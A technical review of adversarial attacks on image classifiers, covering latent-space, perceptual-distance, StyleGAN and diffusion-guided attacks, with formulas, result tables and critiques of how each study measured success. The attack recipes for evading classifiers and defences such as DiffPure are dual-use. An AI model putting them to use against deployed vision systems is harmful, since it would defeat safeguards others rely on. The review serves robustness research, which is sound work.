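Robustness to pixel attacks hardly carries over to latent attacks, or the reverse. Pixel training raised accuracy by almost 39 points under pixel attack but by only 7 under latent attack. Latent training with five steps raised it by 27 points under latent attack and by a quarter of a point under pixel attack. It also raised accuracy on unattacked images, as Stutz and colleagues had found on simpler data, whereas pixel training slightly lowered it.

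Dual training kept most of the pixel robustness but was 7 points less robust to latent attacks than five-step latent training. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they built both versions on TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises a change in the classifier's answer. Adding latent attacks to TRADES raised accuracy under latent attack from 8.92% to 26.82% and lowered accuracy under pixel attack from 46.06% to 42.57%.

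The figures for latent attacks may mix real mistakes with cases where the attack changed the image's correct label. Lin and colleagues noticed that the attack had to alter meaningful parts of the image more to fool classifiers trained on latent attacks. If some of those images no longer showed the original object, the table understates how robust these classifiers are.

### Errors that no attack caused

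The column for unattacked images is a necessary control. Suppose a classifier gets 20% of plain reconstructions wrong and 50% wrong after a latent attack. If the images it already misclassified stay wrong, the attack caused 30 of those 50 percentage points and reversed 30 of every 80 correct answers, or 37.5%. Reporting only the 50% would attribute to the attack errors that came from blurred reconstructions or the classifier's ordinary weaknesses.

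The pixel-trained network in Lin and colleagues' experiment misclassified 26.69% of reconstructions without an attack and 92.77% under latent attack. The attack added about 66 percentage points to the error rate and turned 90% of the correct answers into errors. By the same calculation, it did so for about 74% of correct answers from the dual-trained network and 65% from the network with five-step latent training. Accounting for errors on unattacked reconstructions lowers the apparent damage in each case, but pixel training still gave little protection against latent attacks.

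This control matters more when researchers train a classifier on photographs and attack it with generated images, because the classifier may do worse on any generated image. Lin and colleagues had the opposite problem because they trained on reconstructions. When they tested the ordinary network on the original photographs, its accuracy fell from 74.72% to 67.21% without any attack.

### Attacks that neither kind of training used

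Lin and colleagues also tried seven attacks not used in training. Some apply fog, snow or warping in patterns chosen to fool the classifier, while others limit the pixel change by a different norm.

| Training | Fog | Snow | Elastic warping | Gabor noise | JPEG | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03% | 0.06% | 1.20% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 1.70% | 0.00% |
| Pixel attacks | 19.76% | 46.39% | 50.32% | 50.43% | 10.23% | 41.98% | 21.21% |
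| Latent attacks, one step | 11.12% | 13.82% | 34.07% | 1.50% | 0.26% | 2.27% | 8.59% |
| Latent attacks, five steps | 22.39% | 28.38% | 48.74% | 5.19% | 0.49% | 5.92% | 14.67% |
| Both | 31.78% | 51.19% | 56.09% | 51.61% | 14.31% | 51.36% | 29.68% |

Dual training did best in every column. Its lead over pixel training ranged from about 1 point for Gabor noise (a pattern of fine stripes) to 12 points for fog. Latent training alone helped most against elastic warping, followed by snow and fog, but did little against Gabor noise and almost nothing against the JPEG attack.

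Most of the advantage remained on the original photographs. Under the fog attack, the dual-trained network was 36.25% accurate and the pixel-trained one 23.28%, though the pixel-trained network did slightly better on Gabor noise and on the pixel attack it was trained against. The l1 results are unreliable because Lin and colleagues list the same accuracies, to two decimals, for the photographs and the reconstructions for all four networks with adversarial training. Every other column differs, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

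### Do the gains survive stronger attacks?

Jalal and colleagues had combined the two kinds of training earlier, on MNIST. They searched a VAE's latent space for pairs of codes that produced nearly identical images but different classifier outputs, then trained the classifier to give both images similar outputs. They followed each such step with five epochs of ordinary PGD training and repeated the cycle about ten times. Their results on the MNIST test set under 40-step PGD were as follows.

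| Training | l2 limit 1.5 | l2 limit 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.93% | 76.09% |
| TRADES | 91.88% | 69.59% |
| PGD with latent pairs | 96.26% | 95.21% |

The last row seems to overstate the new network's robustness. When the limit grew by two thirds, the attack's error rate rose from 10.07% to 23.91% on the PGD-trained network, but only from 3.74% to 4.79% on the new one. Athalye and colleagues list such a small rise as a warning sign, because a working attack should succeed significantly more often when the limit is significantly larger. Training on the pairs may have made the network's gradients less useful to PGD without making it as robust as the figures suggest. Running 100 steps instead of 40 changed almost nothing, but that does not rule out this problem, because more steps do not help an attack that is stuck.

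Lin and colleagues' pixel results look more believable, because they claim no gain from dual training there, and accuracy fell only from 37.86% to 36.66% when an image was counted as wrong if any of three pixel attacks fooled the network. They report gains against the latent attack, for which they give a single method, and against the seven unfamiliar attacks. Neither group reports testing its jointly trained networks with AutoAttack or with a latent attack designed to get around the new training, so their results don't show how much of the improvement would remain under such attacks.

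## Attacks limited by perceptual distance

The generator limits the quality of a latent attack, and a GAN search that starts without an original image needs people to check the labels. An attacker can avoid both problems by starting from a labelled test image and limiting how different the changed image looks. This requires a formula for visual difference. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used one, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which is fitted to human judgments.

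### From network features to a distance

LPIPS compares how two images look to a network already trained to classify photographs, often an older one called AlexNet. Each layer of the network outputs a grid of positions, with a list of feature values at each position. The calculation takes five layers and scales every list to length 1. It then subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a learned weight, and adds up the squares. Finally it averages over the positions in each layer and sums over the layers:

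d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖ wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − bₗₚ) ‖₂²

Here aₗₚ and bₗₚ are the scaled lists for the two images at position p of layer l, Nₗ is the number of positions in that layer, and wₗ holds the weights. Suppose a position has two features, with values (3, 4) in one image and (4, 3) in the other. Scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so with weights of 1 the position contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the second image had (6, 8) instead, the position would contribute nothing, because scaling keeps only the proportions between features.

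To fit the weights, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 choices from online workers, who saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the flawed output of small neural networks. The researchers kept the classifying network fixed and adjusted only the weights, so that the two distances would predict which patch people chose. About half of the 1,152 weights for AlexNet ended at zero.

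Across six test sets, LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with 69.8% of human choices. The l2 distance agreed with 63.2%, and one person agreed with another 73.9% of the time. Most of the improvement over l2 came from the network's features, since AlexNet without LPIPS's learned weights reached 68.9%.

LPIPS is based on human similarity judgments of small image patches, chosen partly to keep the meaning of the picture from influencing the answers. It therefore measures how similar two images look, not whether the original label still applies. For example, a few pixels of ink that turn a 5 into a 6 may add little to the LPIPS distance.

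### Replacing the lp ball

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) allow the attacker to use any image within LPIPS distance ε of the original. Their version of LPIPS leaves out the learned weights and takes the square root of the sum, so a limit of 0.5 on their scale corresponds to 0.25 in the formula above with every weight set to 1.

A limit on perceptual distance allows some changes that a small lp ball excludes, such as a slight shift of an outline or a change of tint. Each attack still starts from an image with a known label, and a failed attack counts as a correct answer. This gives a robust accuracy over a fixed test set, which Song and colleagues' GAN search could not provide. However, the limit does not keep images on the data manifold, so the changes may look unnatural. The original label also stays valid only if the limit is small enough, which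 only people can check.

Laidlaw and colleagues designed two attacks for this ball. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) follows the pattern of PGD, but measures the size of each step by its effect on the network's features. If J describes how the features respond to small changes in the pixels, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss, the best step is proportional to

(JᵀJ)⁻¹ ∇L

The inverse makes the step larger in directions where the features respond weakly. After each step, the attack moves the image back inside the ball.

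The second attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), maximises

m(x′) − λ · max( 0, d(x, x′) − ε )

where m is the classifier's highest score for a wrong class minus its score for the right one. The penalty is zero inside the ball. LPA starts with λ at 0.01 and, if the image ends up outside, multiplies λ by ten and tries again, for up to five rounds. A final projection brings back any image that is still too far away.

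Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) replaces the PGD attack used in ordinary adversarial training with a faster version of LPA. One variant measures distance with AlexNet's features and the other with the features of the classifier being trained.

### Accuracy inside and outside the ball

The researchers tested ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. Besides the perceptual attacks, they used five others: two lp attacks, one that altered the image's JPEG encoding, one that shifted its pixels and one that changed its colours. The "All five" column gives the share of images that a network still classified correctly under all of these. The l-infinity limit was 4/255 and the LPIPS limit was 0.5.

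| Training | No attack | l-infinity | l2 | JPEG | Shifted pixels | Colours | All five | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| l2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| PAT, own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 2.4% |
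| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 31.1% | 1.6% |

A network with ordinary training was 89.1% accurate on unattacked images, but only 2.4% accurate under the colour attack and always wrong under the others. The network trained on l-infinity attacks was 55.7% accurate against attacks within the l-infinity bound used in training, but almost never accurate under the perceptual attacks. Training on l2 attacks gave some protection against PPGD and hardly any against LPA.

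Perceptual training also failed against LPA, the stronger attack within the perceptual distance it was meant to cover. It did help against the five attacks not used in training. The AlexNet variant performs about as well as the l2-trained network on unattacked images and under the l-infinity, l2 and JPEG attacks, and better under attacks that shift pixels or change colours.

Part of the benefit comes from training on larger changes. The fast attack used in training doesn't project images back inside its limit at the end, so it can exceed that limit. On CIFAR-10, the variant with its own features had 21.9% accuracy against four unfamiliar attacks combined, compared with at most 4.6% for the lp-trained networks. Its accuracy fell to 5.8% when the projection was added. The AlexNet variant scored 27.8% with a training limit of 1 but 16.7% with a limit of 0.7. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that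 an lp ball large enough to cover all these attacks would make the classifier perform poorly.

### What people noticed

To find out how visible the attacks were, the researchers showed online workers an original and an attacked image for one second each, a quarter-second apart, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected 14,000 answers about 2,800 pairs. For identical pairs, 4.1% of answers were "different".

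| Attack | Limit | Answers of "different" | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| l2 | 1200/255 | 12% | 59.0% |
| Shifted pixels | 0.05 | 17% | 34.7% |
| Colours | 0.06 | 42% | 30.8% |
| PPGD | 0.25 | 7% | 47.9% |
| PPGD | 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA | 0.25 | 14% | 76.5% |
| LPA | 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |

Each attack was tested on a network trained against that kind of attack, and the last column includes images the network misclassified before any attack. Those errors account for about 18 points of the l-infinity figure and 24 points of the PPGD and LPA figures. The perceptual attacks still caused more errors at a similar level of visibility. PPGD at 0.5 was no more visible than the l-infinity attack, and LPA at 0.25 was only slightly more visible.

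Laidlaw and colleagues say LPA remains imperceptible while reducing their best ImageNet-100 network to 2.4% accuracy. But that result used the limit of 0.5, at which workers answered "different" 27% of the time, so they could see many of the changes. A visible change need not alter the label, however, and nobody asked the workers to name the object.

The workers judged images made against perceptually trained networks, so the 9% figure may overstate or understate the visibility of the PPGD images that defeated the l-infinity-trained network.

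Averaged over the images from each attack, LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with visibility. But attacks with the same distance limit can differ in visibility. At each of the three limits tested, workers noticed LPA about two to three times as often as PPGD.

### An autoencoder attack scored by LPIPS

In *SPAT* (2023), Swain, Kumar and colleagues encode an image with an autoencoder, change the code, and decode the result. They treat the decoder and the classifier as one network, so any standard attack can search the codes instead of the pixels. Their formula limits how much the code can change but contains no LPIPS term. They computed LPIPS afterwards to compare the finished images with the originals.

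Against undefended classifiers on CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, most of the latent versions had high success rates and lower LPIPS scores than the pixel attacks. On MNIST, only two of the five latent versions balanced success and LPIPS better than the original pixel attacks.

Swain and colleagues also tested five defended CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench against latent versions of DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Both attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error.

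| Network | No attack | Best known lp attack | Latent DeepFool | Latent Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 66.80% | 67.50% |
| 2 | 92.23% | 66.56% | 60.93% | 61.71% |
| 3 | 88.74% | 66.10% | 53.90% | 54.68% |
| 4 | 88.50% | 64.58% | 57.03% | 59.26% |
| 5 | 87.30% | 62.79% | 8.59% | 9.26% |

The latent attacks reduced every network's accuracy more than the lp attacks did, but the first four networks still classified more than half of the images correctly. Some of the drop may come from the autoencoder, which compresses 3,072 pixel values into 256 numbers, but Swain and colleagues do not report accuracy on unaltered reconstructions. They also do not make clear whether they attacked each defended network directly or reused images made against an undefended one.

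The reported test size was 1,000 images, but 60.93% of 1,000 is not a whole number. Six of the ten accuracies under latent attack match a whole number of images out of 128, which suggests a much smaller test. With 128 images, the margin of error is about ±8 points, which is larger than the drop in accuracy from the lp figure for three of the first four networks.

The fifth network's collapse is harder to explain. Swain and colleagues suggest that training on generated images made it vulnerable, but at least two of the other networks also come from papers about training with generated images, according to their reference list. A fault in loading the network or preparing its inputs could also produce these figures, since guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy.

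Evidence on realism is limited for all five. The researchers report neither LPIPS scores for the attacks on defended networks nor a human study. They designed an autoencoder to keep altered codes within their class, but used it only for MNIST.

### Fooling the metric

LPIPS relies on a neural network, and an attacker can fool that network too. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) started from the patches that Zhang and colleagues had shown to people. They kept 12,227 cases in which everyone had chosen the same distorted patch as closer to the original. They then altered that patch slightly until the metric ranked the other one closer. PGD could change each colour value by up to 1.5% of its range, and a second attack could change only one pixel.

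| Metric | Agreed with people before the attack | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 distance | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

SSIM is an older formula that compares local statistics of the two images, VGG is another photograph classifier, and DISTS is a learned metric that tolerates small differences in texture. The reversal rates cover only the cases where the metric had agreed with people. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the alterations were invisible and assumed that people's choices would stay the same.

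Ghildyal and Liu's attacks raise the LPIPS distance of an image that still looks the same. This error makes an attack seem less realistic than it is and excludes some invisible changes from the LPIPS ball. To pass off a visibly altered image as close to the original, an attacker needs the opposite error, a low LPIPS distance. The same gradients might produce that error, but Ghildyal and Liu did not test this.

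The best evidence for the opposite error comes from Laidlaw and colleagues' human study, where LPA was much more visible than PPGD under the same limit. LPA may have found changes that people see but that barely alter AlexNet's features. It may also have used more of the permitted distance than PPGD, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Checking an attack with a second metric helps only partly. Ghildyal and Liu took 2,726 images whose slightly shifted pixels had fooled the AlexNet version of LPIPS, applied 20 steps of PGD, and tested the results on other metrics. The images reversed 43% of the correct rankings from the VGG version of LPIPS, 33% of those from DISTS and 12% of those from l2 distance.

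Different scores can also favour different attacks. *DASH* (2025), which presents a newer attack, reports SSIM, LPIPS and FID alongside its success rates. Lower LPIPS and FID scores both indicate greater realism, but of four black-box attacks in its CIFAR-10 results, the one with the lowest LPIPS (0.0025) had the highest FID (57.58).

### Metrics built to resist attack

The proposed replacements borrow defences used for classifiers. E-LPIPS averages the LPIPS distance over many randomly transformed copies of the images, but Ghildyal and Liu's transferred images still reversed 33% of its correct rankings. *R-LPIPS* (2023) uses adversarial training to predict which patch people will choose. LipSim trains a network to imitate DreamSim, a newer metric that combines three models. It can offer a certificate of robustness because the network's output can never move farther than its input.

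*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that LPIPS and DreamSim remain vulnerable. It proposes metrics based on adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and claims they are more robust than the earlier proposals.

These metrics mainly address small changes to the pixels. If a metric is the l2 distance between the outputs of a network like LipSim's, changing one image by δ can change the measured distance by at most ‖δ‖₂. This bound is useful for invisible perturbations. But shortening the tail of a 9 can be an l2 change of about 4.5, which may exceed the whole range of distances that the metric normally gives. In that case, the bound barely limits how the metric scores the kind of change that a generator makes.

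## StyleGAN and diffusion attacks on photographs

Song and colleagues' GAN generated digits and small faces. Newer generators can produce convincing images of bedrooms, cars and cats, so an attacker is no longer limited to simple pictures. The attacker still has to know what each picture shows, which is harder with ImageNet's thousand classes than with ten digits.

### Changing a StyleGAN's style and noise

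Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, attacked classifiers through StyleGAN, which has two kinds of input. Style variables control the larger features of the picture. In a bedroom, the top layers set the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers choose the furniture, and the bottom layers set colours and materials. Random noise, added at every layer, fills in fine detail. If y is the style, η the noise and g the generator, the image is g(y, η). The attack repeats one or both of these steps:

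y ← y − ε · sign ∇J( F(g(y, η)), T )

η ← η − δ · sign ∇J( F(g(y, η)), T )

Here F is the classifier, J its loss, and T the wrong label the attacker wants. Each gradient is taken with respect to the variable being changed, and ε and δ are step sizes. If any wrong label will do, T is the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. The attack stops once the classifier is fooled, usually within 15 steps, and sets no limit on the change to the pixels. Noise changes are barely visible, while style changes can recolour a scene or remove an object.

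The researchers used LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects, and CelebA-HQ, which contains 30,000 high-resolution faces. Most attacks started with an image that StyleGAN had generated from a random code rather than with a real photograph.

Three workers labelled each of 4,800 attacked LSUN images. The majority vote matched the intended label for 99.7% of the noise-based images and 98.7% of the style-based ones. These rates are much higher than Song and colleagues' 87 to 89% for digits, but telling a cat from a bedroom is also easier than telling a distorted 4 from a 9.

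In a second test, workers judged whether images were real or generated. They called 74.7% of unaltered StyleGAN images real, compared with 74.3% of the noise-based images and 70.8% of the style-based ones. The attack made the images only slightly less convincing. The test also included 2,400 real photographs, but Poursaeed and colleagues do not report how often workers judged those to be real. Without that figure, the test cannot support their claim that the adversarial images "look indistinguishable from natural images".

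They do not report having people check the faces, whose labels are more doubtful. The classifier sorted faces by gender, and the attack sometimes made women's faces more masculine or removed men's beards, so people may have labelled some of the altered faces differently.

### A certified classifier and a gain in accuracy

Poursaeed and colleagues gave 800 attacked images of cars and cats to an ImageNet classifier certified by randomised smoothing. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on noise-based attacks and 21.7% on style-based attacks. They describe this as breaking the defence, but acknowledge that the lp distances were large, so the images probably lay outside the certified region.

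The labels are probably sound, because the human study covered the same number of images from the same two classes. It is less clear how much of the drop in accuracy the attack caused, because the researchers do not say whether the clean images were photographs or StyleGAN pictures. They also seem to have made the adversarial images against an undefended network. An attack run against the smoothed classifier until it succeeded would have left the accuracy close to zero.

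Training on the attacked images slightly raised accuracy on clean ones.

| Task | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN classification | 88.9% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| CelebA-HQ gender classification | 95.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| Labelling each pixel of a scene | 67.9% | 69.3% | 2.7% | 60.2% |

When the researchers trained on images from Song and colleagues' attack instead, clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points on digits and faces. They attribute the difference to their own images staying closer to the manifold. This explanation fits Stutz and colleagues' finding that on-manifold training lowers test error.

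But the gains are small. Elsewhere the paper gives the LSUN classifier's test accuracy as 87.7%, which differs from 88.9% by twice the reported gain. The paper also doesn't test training on unaltered StyleGAN pictures, which might have helped just as much.

### How a diffusion model draws an image

To train a diffusion model, researchers add noise to photographs in many small steps and teach a network to predict the noise. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and run the steps in reverse. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, use 1,000 steps. At step t, the model turns the noisy image xₜ into a slightly cleaner one:

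x̄ₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · ( xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̃ₜ ) + σₜ n

Here αₜ is the share of the image's variance that survives one step of adding noise, and ᾱₜ is the product of those shares up to step t. The formula subtracts part of the predicted noise ε̃ₜ, rescales the result, and adds fresh noise n scaled by σₜ.

To draw a chosen class y, the model predicts the noise once with the label and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

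ε̃ₜ = (1 + s) · ε(xₜ, y) − s · ε(xₜ)

An attacker adds one more operation after each denoising step, which uses the gradient of the classifier f:

x̃ₜ₋₁ = x̄ₜ₋₁ + σₜ² · sₐ · ∇ log f( target | x̄ₜ₋₁ )

The next step starts from x̃ₜ₋₁. Denoising pulls the picture towards a natural image of class y, while the added gradient, scaled by sₐ, pushes it towards the target label. Huang and Tang also use the gradient at the finished image to improve the starting noise, and repeat the process up to three times. If they have a reference photograph, they blend its most important regions into the picture at every step.

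### Variations on the attack

Dai and colleagues' AdvDiff had already used a gradient step of this kind in 2023. AdvDiffuser, from the same year, adds PGD perturbations during denoising. Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack, also from 2023, starts from a photograph and changes its latent code in a diffusion model. DiffAttack does the same but keeps the result close to the original photograph. A different attack, also called DiffAttack, targets diffusion purifiers.

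Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, use a text prompt to specify the image. At each step, they replace the gradient with a running average of past gradients to avoid sudden changes that spoil the image. They stop applying the gradients once the classifier gives the target label, and resume if further denoising undoes the error. They report a success rate of nearly 100% against the network whose gradients they used.

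Working backwards through the denoising steps takes memory, which limits how many steps an attack can use. In *IDATA*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid storing the steps by making each one exactly reversible. Their attack starts from a real image and changes only the low-frequency part of its code, which carries broad shapes. They claim higher success rates than earlier diffusion attacks.

Using a diffusion model does not guarantee an on-manifold attack. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) argue in *NatADiff* that a gradient from an ordinary classifier often adds only a small perturbation to an otherwise normal generated picture, as PGD does to a photograph. They tested this by averaging a classifier's predictions over cropped, rotated and grey copies of each image. This reduced the success rate from 99.4% to 14.5% for PGD and from 99.6% to 35.2% for AdvDiff with random target labels.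 Their own attack's success rate fell only from 96.9% to 85.7%.

NatADiff has two additions meant to produce visible features of the wrong class. It averages the classifier's answers over transformed copies of the image before taking the gradient, which weakens small perturbations. It also uses a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger" for a burger that the classifier should call a banana. The noise prediction becomes

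ε̂ = ε(xₜ) + 7.5 · [ (1 − μ) · v_true + μ · v_both ]

where v_true is the change in predicted noise when the prompt names the true class, and v_both is the change when it names both. Collins and colleagues set μ to 0.2, so most of the weight stays on the true class. The target is either a random class or the one whose name is closest in meaning to the true class. One image takes 103 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for PGD.

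### Success on undefended and defended classifiers

Collins and colleagues ran several attacks against the same ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on other networks. The figures below are the shares of images misclassified. Only the second column shows white-box results. The Inception column shows how well the attacks transferred, and for the DiffPure column they purified the finished images without letting the attacker adapt to the defence.

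| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained Inception | ResNet-50 behind DiffPure | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs) | 5.3% | 7.6% | 5.8% | – | 58.0 |
| PGD | 99.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 21.9% | – |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 47.1% | 43.3% | 45.9% | 64.1 |
| Content-based attack | 78.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% | 60.8% | 65.0 |
| AdvDiff, random target | 99.6% | 35.0% | 33.5% | 35.0% | 48.9 |
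| AdvDiff, similar target | 99.9% | 42.5% | 41.1% | 42.4% | 50.2 |
| NatADiff, random target | 96.9% | 60.1% | 58.9% | 56.3% | 66.5 |
| NatADiff, similar target | 99.3% | 68.3% | 66.8% | 71.3% | 51.4 |

Adversarial training lowered the success rate of the diffusion attacks by 0.2 to 3.8 percentage points, and by about 1.5 for most of them. The adversarially trained network's error rate on ordinary photographs was also 1.8 points lower, so the training gave almost no protection specific to these attacks.

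This is a weak test of current defences. Collins and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Kurakin and colleagues for the adversarially trained networks. If their training resembled Kurakin's earlier method, which is vulnerable to attacks with several steps, the networks may have had little lp robustness. PGD's failure to transfer to them is weak evidence that they were robust, since it rarely transferred to the undefended Inception either.

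Huang and Tang compared attacks on Inception-v3 and reported how much DiffPure lowered each attack's success rate. The last column of success rates below is the rate on the undefended network minus that drop.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | Randomised smoothing | Behind DiffPure | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.2% | 30.8% | 36.7% | 43.0% | 72.7 | 0.276 |
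| DiffAttack | 88.5% | 44.8% | 54.8% | 54.4% | 48.6 | 0.169 |
| AdvDiffuser | 89.1% | 46.2% | 53.5% | 55.7% | 45.4 | 0.137 |
| AdvDiff | 91.4% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 71.0% | – | – |
| ScoreAdv | 93.4% | 57.6% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 44.9 | 0.124 |

Here adversarial training appears to cut ScoreAdv's success rate by about 36 points, to 57.6%. But Huang and Tang do not say whether the attack could use the defended network's gradients. If they made the images against the undefended network, most of the drop could come from testing them on a different network, rather than from the defence. ScoreAdv's images for Inception-v3 fooled nine other undefended networks between 39.4% and 72.9% of the time, and 57.6% is well within that range.

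The two studies also report different results for AdvDiff. DiffPure lowered AdvDiff's success rate by 20 points in Huang and Tang's test and by 57 to 65 points in Collins and colleagues' test. The two teams attacked different networks, and Collins and colleagues rebuilt AdvDiff on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model.

Some of the errors a classifier makes when DiffPure is used come from the purifier itself. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025), DiffPure raised a classifier's error rate on unattacked photographs from 6.8% to 15.4%. The paper also tested a newer adversarially trained vision transformer, which misclassified 8.4% of clean photographs and 38.9% of those altered by SAE, a comparison attack made against another vision transformer. SAE fooled three older adversarially trained networks only 20.0% to 29.6% of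 the time, perhaps because their designs were less similar to the network it was made against.

*SCOOTER* (2025), a study of whether people notice such attacks, used a ResNet-50 that was the most robust network of its type on RobustBench at an l-infinity radius of 4/255. All six attacks in the study, some of them diffusion-based, succeeded on at least one photograph in common. Adversarial training at this radius therefore does not rule out such attacks, though one shared example does not show how often they succeed.

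### Errors that were there before the attack

The first row of Collins and colleagues' results table shows the error rates on real photographs. Attacks that generate a new picture should be compared with generated pictures that have not been attacked, but the table doesn't include that control.

Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues provide a rough substitute. They used ImageNet class names as prompts for Stable Diffusion and gave the unattacked pictures to a ResNet-50, whose classifications matched the prompts only 40% of the time. Because some names are ambiguous ("drake" can mean a male duck or the musician), the researchers kept only the 466 of 1,000 labels for which the ResNet-50 had classified a generated picture correctly. Even then, its classifications matched the prompts for only 72% of new pictures.

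The remaining 28% could be wrong pictures or ordinary classifier errors. If the adversarially trained Inception would also have misclassified 28% of the pictures in Collins and colleagues' experiment without an attack, then NatADiff with similar targets would have reversed about 54% of the model's correct answers, instead of the reported 66.8%. For AdvDiff with random targets, the figure would be about 8%, instead of 33.5%.

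A small experiment suggests that the true baseline is not far from this. Collins and colleagues generated 50 images with a very weak push from a large vision transformer. That network misclassified 30% of them, and eight networks not used in the attack misclassified 24% to 34%. If the push had caused most of the errors, the attacked network should have made noticeably more than the others. However, the prompts named both classes, so the wording may have caused some of the errors.

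### What FID measures

Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet inception distance in 2017. To compute it, researchers pass two sets of images through an Inception network and record a list of feature values for each image. They then calculate each set's average list, m, and its covariance matrix, C, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The distance is

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ )

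where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the averages are 0 and 0.5 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.2, FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Lower values mean that the sets are more alike.

FID is calculated without labels. Swapping all the labels in a set of 500 cat and 500 dog photographs leaves the images unchanged, so the FID between the relabelled set and the original is exactly zero. A perfect classifier would disagree with every swapped label, so an attack scored by those labels would have a 100% success rate and a perfect FID.

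When Collins and colleagues raised μ, the weight on the prompt that names both classes, from 0.2 to 0.5, the attack's success rate against the adversarially trained ResNet rose from 55.3% to 68.0%, and FID improved from 66.5 to 61.7. But when they looked at the images made at high settings, they found that some contained both objects and others showed only the target class. They chose 0.2 to avoid this.

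FID also depends on the number of images in the set, so scores from sets of different sizes are not comparable. With the same settings, NatADiff scored 66.5 on 2,000 images, 201.1 on 150 and 242.4 on 50. Real photographs scored 58.0 in the same study, worse than the AdvDiff images at 48.9, but this does not show that the attacked images were more realistic than photographs. ScoreAdv's lead of half a point over AdvDiffuser therefore means little.

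Other scores don't compare images with an original or a reference set. The Inception Score rises when a classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes. It too ignores the intended label, and it rose from 26.0 to 32.0 as μ went from 0.2 to 0.5. BRISQUE measures distortions such as blur or noise, and TReS uses a neural network to predict how people would rate an image's quality. NatADiff's images with similar targets scored better than the photographs on BRISQUE (12.0 against 18.1, where lower is better) but worse on TReS (77.9 against 88.6, where higher is better).

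Image quality scores can still show that an attack has badly degraded its images. In the main experiments, NatADiff achieved its highest average success rate, 73.2% over nine networks, with randomly targeted attacks on the large vision transformer. Those images had an FID of 88.0 and an Inception Score of 15.3, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that visible flaws inflated the success rate.

### Where the labels came from

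An attack that starts from a photograph can use the photograph's label as long as the changes do not alter the object, whereas one that starts from noise must rely on the class or prompt given to the generator as its label.

| Study | Assumed label | How the researchers checked it | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursaeed and colleagues | Category of the StyleGAN picture | Three workers per image, on scenes, cars and cats | 0.8% |
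| Huang and Tang | Class given to the diffusion model, with an optional reference photograph | Image scores only | Unknown |
| Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues | Text prompt | ResNet-50, on unattacked pictures | 28% |
| Collins and colleagues | Text prompt | 22 people, on 148 easy classes | 9% |

The ResNet-50 may have misclassified some correct pictures, so the 28% is not a human failure rate. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues also report a CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. This comes closer to checking the label than FID does, but a neural network still computes it.

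Collins and colleagues asked people whether each of 60 NatADiff images contained the true class, the target class or neither. They saw the true class in 91% of cases, the target class in 7% and neither in 2%. If the 9% of cases where people did not see the true class had all been counted as successful attacks, excluding them would lower the 66.8% success rate against the adversarially trained Inception to about 58%.

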